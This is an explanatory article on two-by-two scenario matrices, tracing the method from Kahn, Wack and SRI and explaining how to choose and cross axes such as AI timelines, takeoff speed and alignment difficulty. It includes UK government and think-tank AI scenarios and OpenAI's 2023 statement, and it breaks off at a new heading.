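# Two-by-two scenario matrices for the future of advanced AI

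## What a two-by-two scenario matrix is and where it came from

A two-by-two scenario matrix is a planning tool that sets out four possible futures by combining two uncertainties. Planners pick the two things that matter most to a decision and that they can least predict, give each two opposite outcomes, and write a story about each of the four combinations. The method grew out of American and European business planning between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies, forums and research groups now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence.

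A carmaker's matrix from 1984 shows the bare form. Jay Ogilvy, an American scenario consultant, describes it in Stratfor's *Scenario planning and strategic forecasting* (2015). One of the three big Detroit companies had to think about what kinds of vehicle to build. Its planners could not be sure of the price of fuel, or of whether buyers would hold to traditional values. Crossing the two gives this:

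| | Fuel is cheap | Fuel is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' values change | Cheap fuel, new tastes | Expensive fuel, new tastes |
| Buyers' values stay traditional | Cheap fuel, familiar tastes | Expensive fuel, familiar tastes |

Detroit had planned for the bottom-left cell for decades, and Ogilvy calls it the "official future". With the other three cells in front of them, the company's managers had to ask what they would sell if either assumption failed. By Ogilvy's account they began to think harder about smaller cars, and about minivans and SUVs for buyers with less traditional tastes. (This is a consultant recalling a favourite case thirty years on. It illustrates the method well and proves little about whether the method works.)

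### The terms

In this tradition, a *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future that planners write to test decisions, not to predict. Others use the word more loosely. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins counted more than two dozen definitions and conceded that, in practice, futurists call any alternative future a scenario, even if no one has turned it into a story.

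Every set of scenarios needs a *focal question*, the decision or concern that the planners want the scenarios to inform. Ogilvy points out that scenarios about the future of the galaxy would not help a company decide whether to build a factory outside São Paulo. A *driving force* is a factor outside the planner's control that shapes the answer to the focal question. A team can usually name 70 or 80 factors and forces before it starts to run out of ideas.

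Some of those forces are *predetermined elements*, developments already under way that will appear in every scenario. Pierre Wack, the planner who made scenarios famous at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, explained the idea with a monsoon. If heavy rain falls on the upper basin of the Ganges, something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. This is predictable because the rain has already fallen. Ogilvy's usual example is demography. A *critical uncertainty*, by contrast, is a very important driving force whose outcome is very uncertain.

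Each *axis* of the matrix is a critical uncertainty, and the two opposite outcomes at its ends are its *poles*. Combining one pole from each axis gives four *cells*, or quadrants.

Planners who work this way belong to the *intuitive logics* school. They build a few plausible stories by group judgement, usually without probabilities. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) sorted the field into three main schools, including this one, in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* separates the three by what their followers care about in a future: whether it is plausible for intuitive logics, whether it is preferable for the French school of *la prospective*, and whether it is probable for a more mathematical school that adjusts trends to allow for possible events.

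Readers of matrices about AI need a few more terms. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, and a *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Timelines* refers to the time until AGI or transformative AI arrives. *Takeoff* is the transition, slow or fast, from the first AGI to much stronger systems. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

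Suppose a science ministry has to decide how to spend ten years of funding for AI safety research. It could build a matrix with short or long timelines on one axis and easy or hard alignment on the other. If timelines are long and alignment is hard, basic research has time to produce results. If timelines are short and alignment is hard, the ministry will have to rely on what researchers already know, and might do better to spend the money on monitoring. The same grant programme looks wise in the first case and too slow in the second, and planners build the matrix to show such differences.

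### The eight stages of the standard method

Most of the work in building a matrix comes before anyone draws it. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, give the standard procedure in eight stages:

1. Setting the agenda: define the issue of concern, the process and the timescale.
2. Determining the driving forces: participants work alone first, then as a group.
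3. Clustering the driving forces: the group discusses, tests and names clusters of related forces.
4. Defining the cluster outcomes: give each cluster two outcomes that are extreme but still highly plausible.
5. Impact/uncertainty matrix: find the two factors, A and B, that combine the most impact with the most uncertainty.
6. Framing the scenarios: define the extreme outcomes of the two factors, A1 and A2, B1 and B2.
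7. Scoping the scenarios: build a set of broad descriptors for the four scenarios.
8. Developing the scenarios: sub-groups write the storylines, with key events, their order and why they happen.

Stage 3, which groups forces into clusters, affects what an axis means. In a town-planning example, Wright and colleagues put eight forces into a cluster named "level of growth in inner city housing". The forces include interest rates, land zoning, the supply of cheap brownfield sites and the demand for property to rent out. If that cluster became an axis, a single scale from low to high would represent all eight forces, some of which could easily move in opposite directions.

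Ogilvy also has eight steps, but he divides them differently. His group chooses the two axes at step five, after voting on which forces are most important and most uncertain, and writes the stories at step six. The last two steps cover what the stories imply for the organisation's options, and the early indicators managers could use to tell which scenario is coming about. Wright and colleagues' eight stages end once the stories are written. They name better decisions as one of three common aims of scenario work, along with understanding causes and challenging conventional thinking, but they treat comparing options against the scenarios as a separate, later exercise.

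Practitioners who agree on the steps can still interpret the finished matrix differently. In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) found two distinct interpretations within the intuitive logics school alone.

### Kahn, the Hudson Institute and Shell

The American strategist Herman Kahn usually gets the credit for inventing scenarios. In the late 1940s, as a young defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, he began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Art Kleiner reports in *The man who saw the future*, published in strategy+business, that the name "scenario" came from Leo Rosten, one of Kahn's friends in the film business. Something similar was happening in France at the same time, around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel.

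Kahn went on to direct the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and extended the method from war to business. In December 1969 the institute began a study of the future of the corporation. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, links the study to a growing distrust of forecasts. Corporate planners were making projections from national income, consumer spending and cash flow, and critics complained that such figures could only extend past trends. Kahn wanted planners to write stories about futures in which those trends did not continue.

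Shell had the same trouble with its forecasts. In 1965 it introduced a computer-driven system, Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead, while many of the company's commitments ran for much longer. That year it also assigned a staff planner, Ted Newland, to think about the future. Two years later, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archive, Newland and Wack joined a Hudson Institute exercise that looked as far ahead as 2000.

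That first exercise produced two scenarios. In the one Shell's planners named the "Belle Epoque", growth continued, no general shortage of raw materials appeared, and multinational companies came to dominate world trade. In the "World of Internal Contradictions", governments intervened in the economy, supplies tightened, and the oil majors declined and died. The scenarios rested on a single contrast between open markets and state control, which nobody had yet combined with a second contrast to form a matrix.

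### The grid at Shell Française

Wack crossed two uncertainties in Paris while working for Shell Française, the group's French company. He published the result in *Scenarios*, an article for the *Harvard Business Review* (Wack, 1985). Shell had asked about a dozen of its operating companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead, and France had two large unknowns. One was the supply of natural gas, which was new to the country and was the only fuel that could compete with oil. The other was France's oil regime, which favoured national companies and kept Shell's market share down, but which the European Community might force the government to liberalise. Gas could be plentiful or scarce, and the regime could change or stay as it was, so Wack had four potential scenarios.

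The first difficulty was that working out each scenario in the detail of a normal Shell plan would have almost quadrupled the work. Wack described a second, more serious difficulty: "simply combining obvious uncertainties did not help much with decision making", and the exercise led only to obvious, simplistic and conflicting strategies. For example, an oil company would expand in France if the market were liberalised and gas were scarce, but hold back if the market were closed and gas were plentiful. Managers who already knew that gas and regulation were uncertain would get only conflicting advice from the grid.

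Wack called such work *first-generation scenarios*. He thought that in most of them planners merely put numbers on the possible outcomes of an obvious uncertainty, such as an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel. He wanted *decision scenarios*, which rest on a sound analysis of how the world works and lead managers to change their assumptions about it.

He objected only to stopping at the grid. He held that planners can hardly ever jump straight to decision scenarios, and that they need first-generation scenarios to understand the system they are dealing with. By studying the uncertainties closely, his team discovered that some of them were not uncertain at all.

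The French case is limited as evidence because Wack was describing his own early attempt some fifteen years later, in an article recommending the approach that replaced it. He also did not follow anything like the eight stages. Thomas Chermack reports in *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* that no notes survive to explain how or why Wack chose those two variables. A modern workshop that starts from 80 forces may find a less obvious pair, but it should expect the same result as Wack if it votes for the two uncertainties everyone is already talking about.

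### How Wack made the oil scenarios

Wack joined Newland at Shell's headquarters in 1971, and his first set of scenarios there failed in the same way as the French one. The set had four scenarios, but they didn't come from crossing two axes. The first was a surprise-free future, taken almost unchanged from the old planning system. In one of the others, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take; in another, economic growth fell by half; and in the last, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Top management could see nothing to do in response to any of them.

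Wack did not attribute this to a fear of uncertainty. The same managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling without being able to know what they would find. But for drilling, they could structure their judgement with geological theory, surveys and comparisons with similar rock. The scenarios set out uncertainties without including any means of judging them.

So his team turned to the main actors, the oil-producing countries, the consuming countries and the companies, and asked what each would do in its own interest. The team expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years and then shrink, as production overtook new discoveries. Its government would then stop expanding output and try to raise prices. Saudi Arabia had a different reason to hold back. The oil companies' reasoning implied that it would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but that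 would earn its government more money than it could usefully spend, so leaving the oil in the ground made more sense.

Wack then drew a second four-cell chart. He used it to sort the exporting countries by their reserves and their capacity to absorb oil revenue, not to generate futures. He concluded that no exporter had both ample reserves and enough use for the money to want to pump them out. Meanwhile, demand for imported oil was climbing fast in the United States, Europe and Japan. Whether producers would keep meeting that demand had looked uncertain, but once the team had worked out who would have to pump the oil and why they would not, a disruption looked almost predetermined.

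The team then had to convince Shell's managers of this. In September 1972 it presented six scenarios in two families. The A family began with a disruption of supply and explored three responses: private enterprise, government intervention, or no solution, ending in an energy crisis. The B family assumed there would be enough oil, and Wack's team designed it to show how implausible that assumption was. Its "three miracles" scenario required huge discoveries in every oil province at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no wars or accidents, since there would be no spare capacity to cover them.

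The presentation impressed people, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. Wack concluded that his real target was what he called the manager's microcosm, the private model of the world a person uses to make decisions. For the 1973 set, the team therefore made the disruption part of the surprise-free future and drew the scenarios as a river with rapids ahead. Two "phantom" scenarios delayed the disruption by five and fifteen years, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for one that came late.

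Shell's famous oil scenarios did not come from a matrix. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) write in *Living in the Futures* that two-by-two matrices were "never core to the Shell practice". Both worked at Shell, and they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team. Their claim is more credible because, as insiders, they had little reason to deny Shell credit for the most popular technique in the field. The size of Shell's scenario sets also fits, since a two-by-two matrix produces four scenarios. By their account, the early sets had six or seven, three was common by the mid-1970s, and two became the norm from 1989.

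Whatever success Shell had with its oil scenarios came from years of work on who wanted what in the oil market, so it isn't evidence for two-by-two matrices. Wack's team was right that a disruption would come, but the A family of scenarios placed it in 1975 and it came in the autumn of 1973. *Ghost in a Shell* argues that the story of Shell's foresight is partly a myth that Wack and his successors built up in the 1980s, and that the scenarios were also meant to influence governments and the public.

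### Who made the matrix

Bishop and colleagues credit the matrix to Wack, in the 1970s, while other futurists credit Ogilvy. The two groups are mostly referring to different things, one to the drawing and the other to the procedure.

Wack has the better claim to the diagram itself. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* reproduces the French grid as his first two-by-two matrix and dates the exercise to 1968, although the chart in Wack's own article is titled "1970 scenarios". The standard method is distinctive for how it chooses the axes, since crossing two either/or questions is not much of an invention. Participants collect dozens of forces, vote on their importance and uncertainty, and keep the top two. There is no sign that Wack did any of this in Paris, and he moved away from the grid soon afterwards.

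The evidence points to SRI, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organisation in California, as the source of the procedure. SRI's *Scenario planning* says the institute was among the first to formalise the technique, and lists Shell, ARCO and DuPont among the companies that have used its approach. Ogilvy worked there in the 1980s as research director of a programme on values and lifestyles, according to the biographical page *Jay Ogilvy*. The Detroit matrix dates from those years, and one of its two axes is consumer values, the subject of his programme. Crawford cites a 1984 work by Ogilvy and Mandel for intuitive logics as a whole. Fosbrook also reproduces two SRI diagrams of branching futures, one labelled "Adept-Inept" and the other "Open/Closed", so planners there liked to frame futures as opposites.

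None of this is proof, and the account of the Detroit case is Ogilvy's own. But Ogilvy and his colleagues at SRI are the likeliest makers of the method as people now practise it. (Confusingly, futurists also speak of an "SRI matrix", which is something else: a table with four or so ready-made scenarios as its columns, such as best case and worst case, and topics such as population and technology as its rows.)

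Peter Schwartz did the most to popularise the matrix, and his career helps to explain why people think of it as Shell's. He directed a centre at SRI that studied the business environment, then ran Shell's scenario team from 1982 to 1986, according to Edge's *Peter Schwartz*. He later helped to found the Global Business Network, a consultancy, with Ogilvy and Napier Collyns, another Shell veteran. (Ogilvy's biography gives the year as 1987, and *Ghost in a Shell* gives 1988.) Schwartz's 1991 book *The Art of the Long View* became a best-seller. Wilkinson and Kupers say many people believe the matrix is Shell's method because he promoted it at the consultancy. Crawford notes that intuitive logics is called both the "Shell approach" and the "SRI school", which probably added to the confusion.

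After Schwartz's book, the matrix became the default scenario method. Bishop and colleagues think it is an excellent technique but regret its success, because most practitioners no longer know that more than two dozen other techniques exist. Collyns regretted how short the process had become. At a celebration in London in 2002 of thirty years of scenarios at Shell, he recalled that the original insights had taken years of research and many rewritings. By then, strategy+business reported from the discussion, the method seemed to have shrunk to a workshop of three or four days, after which people went back to business as usual. Ogilvy, by comparison, allows three or four months for a full project.

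## Choosing the two uncertainties

Two axes leave out nearly everything a planning group knows, so the usefulness of a matrix depends heavily on how the group picks them. Five of the eight standard stages lead up to that choice.

### From a focal question to eight clusters

In stage 1 the group settles the focal question and the time horizon. Wright, Cairns and Goodwin, in *Teaching scenario planning*, want the question to concern one organisation's problem, because participants then have something to judge each factor against. They think scenarios about the world in general can deal with most factors only superficially. The UK's Government Office for Science instead wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) for every department, and leaves each policy team to ask what each future would mean for its own area. A central office can hardly do otherwise, but a labour ministry that uses these scenarios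 has to work with uncertainties that other people chose with other questions in mind.

The horizon affects what counts as uncertain. GO-Science's first scenario set, developed in 2023, and its 2026 update both look ahead to 2030. GO-Science kept almost the same uncertainties in the update but rewrote all the evidence behind them. Even the lowest capability score in the update means AI systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. For this horizon, then, further growth in capability is a predetermined element, and only the amount is uncertain.

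*Driver Mapping* (2024), a worksheet from the UK government's Futures Toolkit, allows 30 to 45 minutes for making the long list of factors in stage 2. Groups of four to ten people write one driver on each sticky note, build on each other's ideas and hold back criticism. They work through political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental (PESTLE) headings to make sure they look widely. Wright and colleagues have found that such headings seldom lead to new insights, because participants mostly write down general things they already knew.

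The wording of the notes matters because a critical uncertainty has to be able to turn out either way. *Driver Mapping* recommends "Sustained economic growth in China" over "The Economy" because it is clearer, but it also states an outcome. The sample notes in Wright and colleagues' account of the eight stages mostly avoid this by starting with words such as "level of", "extent of" and "rate of". For AI, "extent to which governments share the results of safety tests" would be a better note than "AI safety".

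Stage 3, *clustering*, turns the notes into a handful of larger factors. In a project that Wright and colleagues ran, six business students stuck 81 factors bearing on health and education in Sub-Saharan Africa on a wall and spent about an hour arranging them into eight clusters. The only rule was that arrows showing cause and effect, or order in time, had to connect every factor in a cluster to every other, directly or through a chain. The students then gave each cluster a name that covered everything in it. They kept all 81 factors because they would use them again when they wrote the stories.

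A cluster about AI might include investment in data centres, the supply of chips and electricity, and the amount of AI research that AI systems do themselves. The arrows are easy to draw because investment buys chips, chips need electricity, and stronger systems speed up research and attract more investment. The cluster could be called "Speed of capability growth". But factors in one cluster may not move together, as with inner city housing. GO-Science had this problem with its 2023 set, where a single uncertainty covered both how widely people use AI and how that affects jobs. It split the two in 2026, after comments from peer reviewers. Firms could adopt AI widely and still cut few jobs if it mostly helped people with their existing work.

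### Setting the poles and filling in the chart

The poles in stage 4 have to be extreme but still plausible, and GO-Science's pair for global cooperation is a good example. At one end, rivalry over powerful military AI leads to fragmentation and conflict, and disrupts supply chains. At the other, countries still compete and militarise AI, but they agree on shared standards for governing it. A more extreme pole, at which they all disarmed by 2030, would be much less useful because it is less plausible.

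A pole can easily combine too many variables. *Scenarios: facilitation worksheet* (2024), also from the Futures Toolkit, gives a sample axis about a pandemic. One pole is a short pandemic with decisive responses, a fast vaccine and no recurrence, and the other is a long one with disorganised responses, a slow vaccine and recurrence. A pandemic with disorganised responses but a fast vaccine would fit neither pole.

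The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used much tighter definitions in its scenarios for advanced AI. Its "clear front-runner" means one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and its "automated AI R&D" means AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. These are less evocative than a pandemic with a full story, but each either happens or doesn't, and a reader could check which a few years later.

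Stage 5 uses the *impact and predictability chart*. Participants write the name of each cluster on a new note and place it from left to right by its impact on the focal question, then up or down by its predictability. Wright and colleagues stress to participants that predictability refers to the outcome of an event, not to whether the event will happen. For example, the United States will hold a presidential election in 2028, but the result is hard to predict, so the note goes at the unpredictable end. The positions are relative, so the group only has to decide whether a factor is more uncertain than its neighbour, not whether it is "really" uncertain.

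The group chooses the two axes from the factors with high impact and low predictability. Factors with high impact and high predictability are the predetermined elements, and the group should act on those without waiting for scenarios. It can set aside or track the rest.

The high-impact, high-uncertainty corner usually holds more than two clusters, so Wright and colleagues ask which clusters' outcomes would make a real difference to the organisation. In the Futures Toolkit's scenarios worksheet, the group instead starts with at least ten critical uncertainties, divides them into two categories, such as technological and social, and votes for one axis from each.

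### The 25-chip vote

Ogilvy and Schwartz have a quicker method that doesn't use the chart. Each participant spreads 25 chips over the list of factors, giving more to those that seem both important and uncertain. The facilitator counts the chips, and the factors with the most become candidates for the axes. Twenty people can do this in a few minutes, and quiet participants get an equal say.

A chip count combines judgements of importance and uncertainty into one number, which can hide the difference between them. Suppose a participant scores two factors out of ten in her head. She gives the growth of computing power 9 for importance and 4 for uncertainty, and public trust in AI 6 for each. If she multiplies the scores, both factors come to 36 and get the same number of chips. But the growth of computing power is close to a predetermined element and should appear in all four stories, while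 public trust could rise or fall and might make an axis. The chart would show this difference because it plots importance and uncertainty separately.

If she adds the scores instead, computing power comes out ahead, 13 to 12. Nobody has told her whether to multiply or add, other participants may be using a different method, and the facilitator can't tell from the total which method anyone used. Multiplying would also give 36 to a factor with 4 for importance and 9 for uncertainty, even though that factor hardly matters to the decision. Chips are a sensible way to cut 80 factors to a dozen, but for the final choice it is better to keep the two scores separate.

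### The same list for two readers

An uncertainty's impact depends on the question being asked, so the same list of uncertainties can produce different axes. For example, a labour ministry might have to decide how to spend its retraining money over the next ten years, while an AI safety institute has to decide which research to fund over the same period. Both start with the same six uncertainties and agree on how uncertain each one is. The scores here are invented and run from 1 to 10.

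| | Uncertainty of the outcome | Impact for the labour ministry | Impact for the safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Takeoff speed | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Difficulty of alignment | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Number of leading developers | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| International coordination | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Readiness of workers | 6 | 9 | 1 |

Suppose each group drops every factor that scores below 6 for uncertainty, then takes the two with the highest impact. Both drop the number of leading developers. This is at least defensible, because GO-Science expects frontier development to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, although it still lists the distribution of AI among its critical uncertainties. The ministry is left with readiness of workers and timelines, and the institute with difficulty of alignment and takeoff speed, so their matrices share no axis. If alignment turns out to be hard,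 the ministry may have far worse problems than retraining, but the best way to spend a retraining budget barely changes.

Takeoff speed, the institute's second axis, scored only one point higher than international coordination, and such scores are not that precise. If the institute had followed the Futures Toolkit and chosen one technological and one social axis, it would have picked alignment and coordination, and its four scenarios would have dealt much more with politics. A group with scores this close should probably sketch both matrices before choosing one.

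### Strategic parameters

*Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a literature review by Matthijs Maas, calls factors like these *strategic parameters*. Maas defines them as features of the world that largely determine what kind of challenge AI governance faces, and so which policies are necessary, workable or beneficial. He divides them into technical parameters, such as timelines and the difficulty of alignment; deployment parameters, which concern who is likely to build advanced AI and how they will use it; and governance parameters, such as existing regulation and how much people trust developers. Five of the six uncertainties in the table fit easily into this scheme. The sixth, readiness of workers, has no obvious place in it, perhaps because researchers in AI governance worry more about extreme risks than about jobs.

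"Strategic parameter" is a slightly wider term than "critical uncertainty". By Maas's definition, a strategic parameter has to matter greatly but doesn't have to be uncertain, so his parameters would cover the whole high-impact side of the chart. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* borrows the term from another of his reviews, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, and narrows it to dimensions of uncertainty, which brings it close to "critical uncertainty". "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which here includes extinction and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Some researchers list fourteen or more such dimensions of uncertainty, so anyone drawing a matrix still has to choose two.

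Maas adds that different views of these parameters lie behind different approaches to AI governance. People who disagree about policy often already disagree about timelines or alignment. This is awkward for a scenario group, because stage 5 assumes that its members can roughly agree on where to put each note.

### When experts disagree about what is uncertain

Good evidence shows that AI experts disagree, and that discussion doesn't always resolve their disagreements. Convergence Analysis cites a large survey of AI researchers in which respondents gave very different answers to many questions, and the answers shifted with the phrasing. It also cites a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The two groups debated for months, with an incentive to persuade each other, but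 didn't converge on the risk of human extinction from AI.

Averaging participants' uncertainty scores can hide disagreement between them. Suppose five of ten participants are sure that AGI is less than five years away, and the other five are sure that it is decades off. Each rates the uncertainty of timelines at 2 out of 10. The average is also 2, so the group discards the factor it disagrees about most. A facilitator can catch this by having people write down the outcome they expect as well as how sure they are. If confident participants expect opposite outcomes, the group as a whole is uncertain.

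Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, recommend structured argument where opinions differ widely. In dialectical inquiry, participants develop opposing positions and test them against each other. In devil's advocacy, someone has the job of attacking whatever the group favours. Both methods make people explain their reasoning. The forecasting tournament is a reason not to expect participants to agree afterwards, but choosing the axes doesn't require agreement. If a disagreement about an important factor survives serious argument, that is a good reason to make the factor an axis.

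Another remedy is to replace the vote with stated criteria. CFG started with 25 candidate parameters, all of which could change major decisions about AI. It cut these to nine by dropping factors that seemed to work mainly through others on the list, such as public backlash and the supply of chips, and factors that seemed to be mainly results of others, such as job loss.

Stating the criteria lets outsiders see the reasons for a choice and object to them. This doesn't remove disagreements between experts, but it makes them much easier to find. For example, CFG dropped a sudden takeoff because it would mostly just make misalignment more likely, whereas Convergence Analysis names takeoff among the most commonly cited parameters. CFG also dropped job loss, which it considered a consequence of how autonomous AI systems become, while GO-Science treated job displacement as a separate uncertainty.

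### When the group votes for what is in the news

Frances O'Brien taught scenario planning to more than 1,000 participants over 15 years at Warwick Business School. Wright and colleagues report her finding that participants' scenarios tended to repeat whatever the media were then emphasising, such as terrorism, which she called "future myopia". Participants also kept returning to exchange rates, interest rates and the state of the British economy. This is a teacher's account of her own classes, without a control group, but it covers many classes and seems plausible.

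AI is probably a bad case, because there is so much news about it. Wright and colleagues describe a related habit, in which participants treat what they find on the internet as knowledge without asking who produced it and what the producer stood to gain. Much of the information about AI comes from companies with products to sell or money to raise.

O'Brien's main remedy was to have people list factors alone before the group met to cluster them, and to push them beyond the usual headings. She reported that this produced a richer and more diverse set of factors. Wright and colleagues also bring in what practitioners call "remarkable people", outsiders who can widen the group's thinking. CFG's causal test helps too. One of its 25 candidates was the outcome of the November 2024 American presidential election, which must have seemed very important when the project began that August. CFG left it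 out of the final nine because its effects would come mainly through other things, such as export controls and rivalry with China.

A more thorough remedy is to reason backwards from outcomes to causes. Wright and colleagues argue that the standard method leads to unsurprising scenarios because participants start from present causes and work forwards. In the *backwards logic* method, participants start from the organisation's objectives. They imagine extreme success and extreme failure on each one, list what could cause these outcomes, and then ask whether the outcomes could plausibly be even more extreme. For a labour ministry, extreme failure might be unemployment doubling in two years. Rapid automation could cause that, but so could a collapse in AI investment that dragged down the rest of the economy. A group thinking only about how fast AI improves might well miss the second cause.

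Ogilvy and Schwartz also teach *inductive* scenario building, which skips the ranking. In the two-by-two method, which is *deductive*, the group chooses the axes and derives the stories from them. An inductive group writes stories first and looks for a structure afterwards. It might begin with single striking events, such as a large bank closing its graduate scheme, and work out what led to each and what would follow. Or it might begin with the official future, which managers already expect. A ministry's official future might be that AI spreads gradually and that people who lose their jobs find new ones within a year. The group writes this down, lists every condition it depends on, and builds other stories in which those conditions fail.

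With this freedom, nothing ensures that the stories will differ as much as the four cells of a matrix do, and people who weren't in the room have no simple diagram showing how the stories relate. The group may also take its striking events straight from the headlines. That is less likely if it starts from the official future, because it is then examining its own organisation's assumptions, which are rarely in the news.

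### When an axis is really a choice

A driving force is by definition outside the planner's control, but groups easily forget this when they vote, because the things they work on every day feel important. The labour ministry in the table made this mistake when it chose the readiness of workers, which depends partly on the ministry's own training programmes. In two of its four cells workers are ready, perhaps partly because the ministry spent its money well. The ministry can't use those cells to decide how to spend the money, because an answer is already built into their stories.

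The same factor can be an outside uncertainty for one reader and a choice for another. A labour ministry can't do much about timelines, but a leading AI company affects them whenever it decides how much to spend on its next model. Convergence Analysis points out that some parameters are rigid features of the world, while others, such as whether international safety standards exist, depend on policies that people are pursuing now. In an earlier post, *Components of strategic clarity*, Maas had already separated these two kinds of factor, treating timelines and takeoff speeds as part of the problem, and export controls, arms control treaties and company policies as possible solutions.

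GO-Science dealt with this by leaving new UK government policy out of its scenarios, so that departments could test policies against them. It kept global cooperation as an uncertainty, which seems right because the UK is only one of many countries that influence it. Leaving out new policy may make the scenarios look gloomier than they need to, and GO-Science notes that more positive futures are possible with the right intervention.

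*Driver Mapping* includes an exercise in which participants map their organisation's influence over the key drivers, but allots it only ten minutes at the end of the workshop, if time allows. The exercise would be more useful before the vote, while the group can still reconsider which drivers belong on the list.

A group usually has only partial influence over a factor, and it can often split the factor into a part it controls and a part it doesn't. The labour ministry could treat its training budget as an option to test, and use as its axis how quickly displaced workers learn new jobs when training is available, which it can't decide. Crossing that axis with timelines gives four worlds in which a large training budget might pay off or go to waste.

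## Crossing the two axes, and what happens when they are linked

Once a group has chosen its two uncertainties, stage 6 takes a few minutes. The group pairs A1 and A2 with B1 and B2, which gives the cells A1B1, A1B2, A2B1 and A2B2. A safety institute that chose the difficulty of alignment and the speed of takeoff would get easy alignment with a slow takeoff, easy with fast, hard with slow, and hard with fast.

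A group that crosses two axes assumes that either pole of one can occur with either pole of the other. If A1 rules out B1, no scenario is possible in the A1B1 cell. The group also assumes that the outcome on one axis doesn't largely determine the outcome on the other. If A1 nearly always brings B1 and A2 nearly always brings B2, the group has two serious scenarios and two far-fetched ones.

### What a link does to the cells

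Suppose each pole has a 50% chance. The table gives invented probabilities for the four cells, depending on how tightly the axes are linked.

| | A1B1 | A1B2 | A2B1 | A2B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Strong link | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Complete link | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

With the strong link, B1 has an 80% chance if A1 happens and a 20% chance if A2 does. The matrix looks the same in all three cases, with four boxes of equal size. Intuitive logics teams usually attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so a reader can't tell that two of the boxes are four times as likely as the other two.

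A weak link between the axes does little harm. In the Detroit matrix, expensive fuel might itself have changed some buyers' tastes, but plenty of people would have kept their old tastes and paid more for fuel, so all four cells were worth planning for. The link would be a bigger problem in a matrix that crossed the speed of takeoff with the number of leading AI developers. A fast takeoff could carry one developer far ahead before anyone else could copy it, while a slow one gives competitors time to catch up. A fast takeoff could end with a dozen developers still level only if they all made the same advances within weeks of each other.

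Some links between axes come only from the wording of the poles. In a guide to the method from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), a sample axis for the pace of AI adoption runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". A group that crossed this axis with social cohesion would struggle to fill the cell where adoption is equitable but society is falling apart, because the pole already includes fairness. When the guide itself crosses the pace of adoption with social cohesion, it uses only "fast" and "slow", which mostly avoids the problem.

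Timelines and takeoff can get tangled in the same way. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague for measuring takeoff speed and prefers to measure it by AI's effects on the world. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She would measure takeoff speed by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

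Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extreme risks now expect AGI very soon, followed by a very slow takeoff. This view counts as short timelines only if "timelines" means the time until AGI. If it means the time until transformative AI, and AGI arrives next year but takes thirty years to change much, then timelines are long by definition. That definition leaves the cell for short timelines and slow takeoff almost empty, regardless of any evidence about AI.

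Links can also be causal, or both axes can depend on a third factor. Heavy investment in chips, for example, would speed up research and make it cheaper for firms to adopt the results.

A group can test for all of these with one exercise. Each participant writes down how likely B1 is, then imagines learning that A1 has definitely happened, and writes the number down again. They repeat this for A2, and then swap the axes. If the numbers hardly move, the axes are close to independent. If they move a lot, the group should try to sketch the least likely cell in a few sentences before going further. (With two axes there are only four combinations to inspect, so nobody needs the formal consistency checks that larger sets of dimensions call for.)

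If the sketch fails, the group can reword the poles, replace an axis or write only three scenarios. It can also deliberately keep the weak cell. Wack's "three miracles" scenario was useful because managers could see how much would have to go right for oil to stay plentiful.

### The cell OpenAI preferred

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman. It described in words a matrix in which AGI could come soon or far in the future, and the takeoff after it could be slow or fast.

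| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | The safest quadrant, in the view of many at OpenAI | AGI soon, then a sudden jump |
| Long timelines | AGI late, then gradual change | AGI late, then a sudden jump |

Altman gave his reasons for the choice in a single sentence. Shorter timelines seemed to him to make coordination easier. They also seemed more likely to lead to a slower takeoff, because there would be less of a *compute overhang*, meaning existing computing power that developers could use for AGI as soon as they learned how to build it. A slower takeoff would leave more time to work out through experiments how to make AI safe, and for society to adapt.

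The last reason is about the takeoff axis alone, and the rest of the statement relies heavily on it. Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place. But the reason about overhang is a claim that one axis influences the other. OpenAI's case for its favourite cell therefore depends on the axes being linked, which planners normally try to avoid.

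The statement is also hard to place in one column, because Altman expected that even a transition that started slowly would go "pretty quickly in the final stages".

### The argument for short timelines

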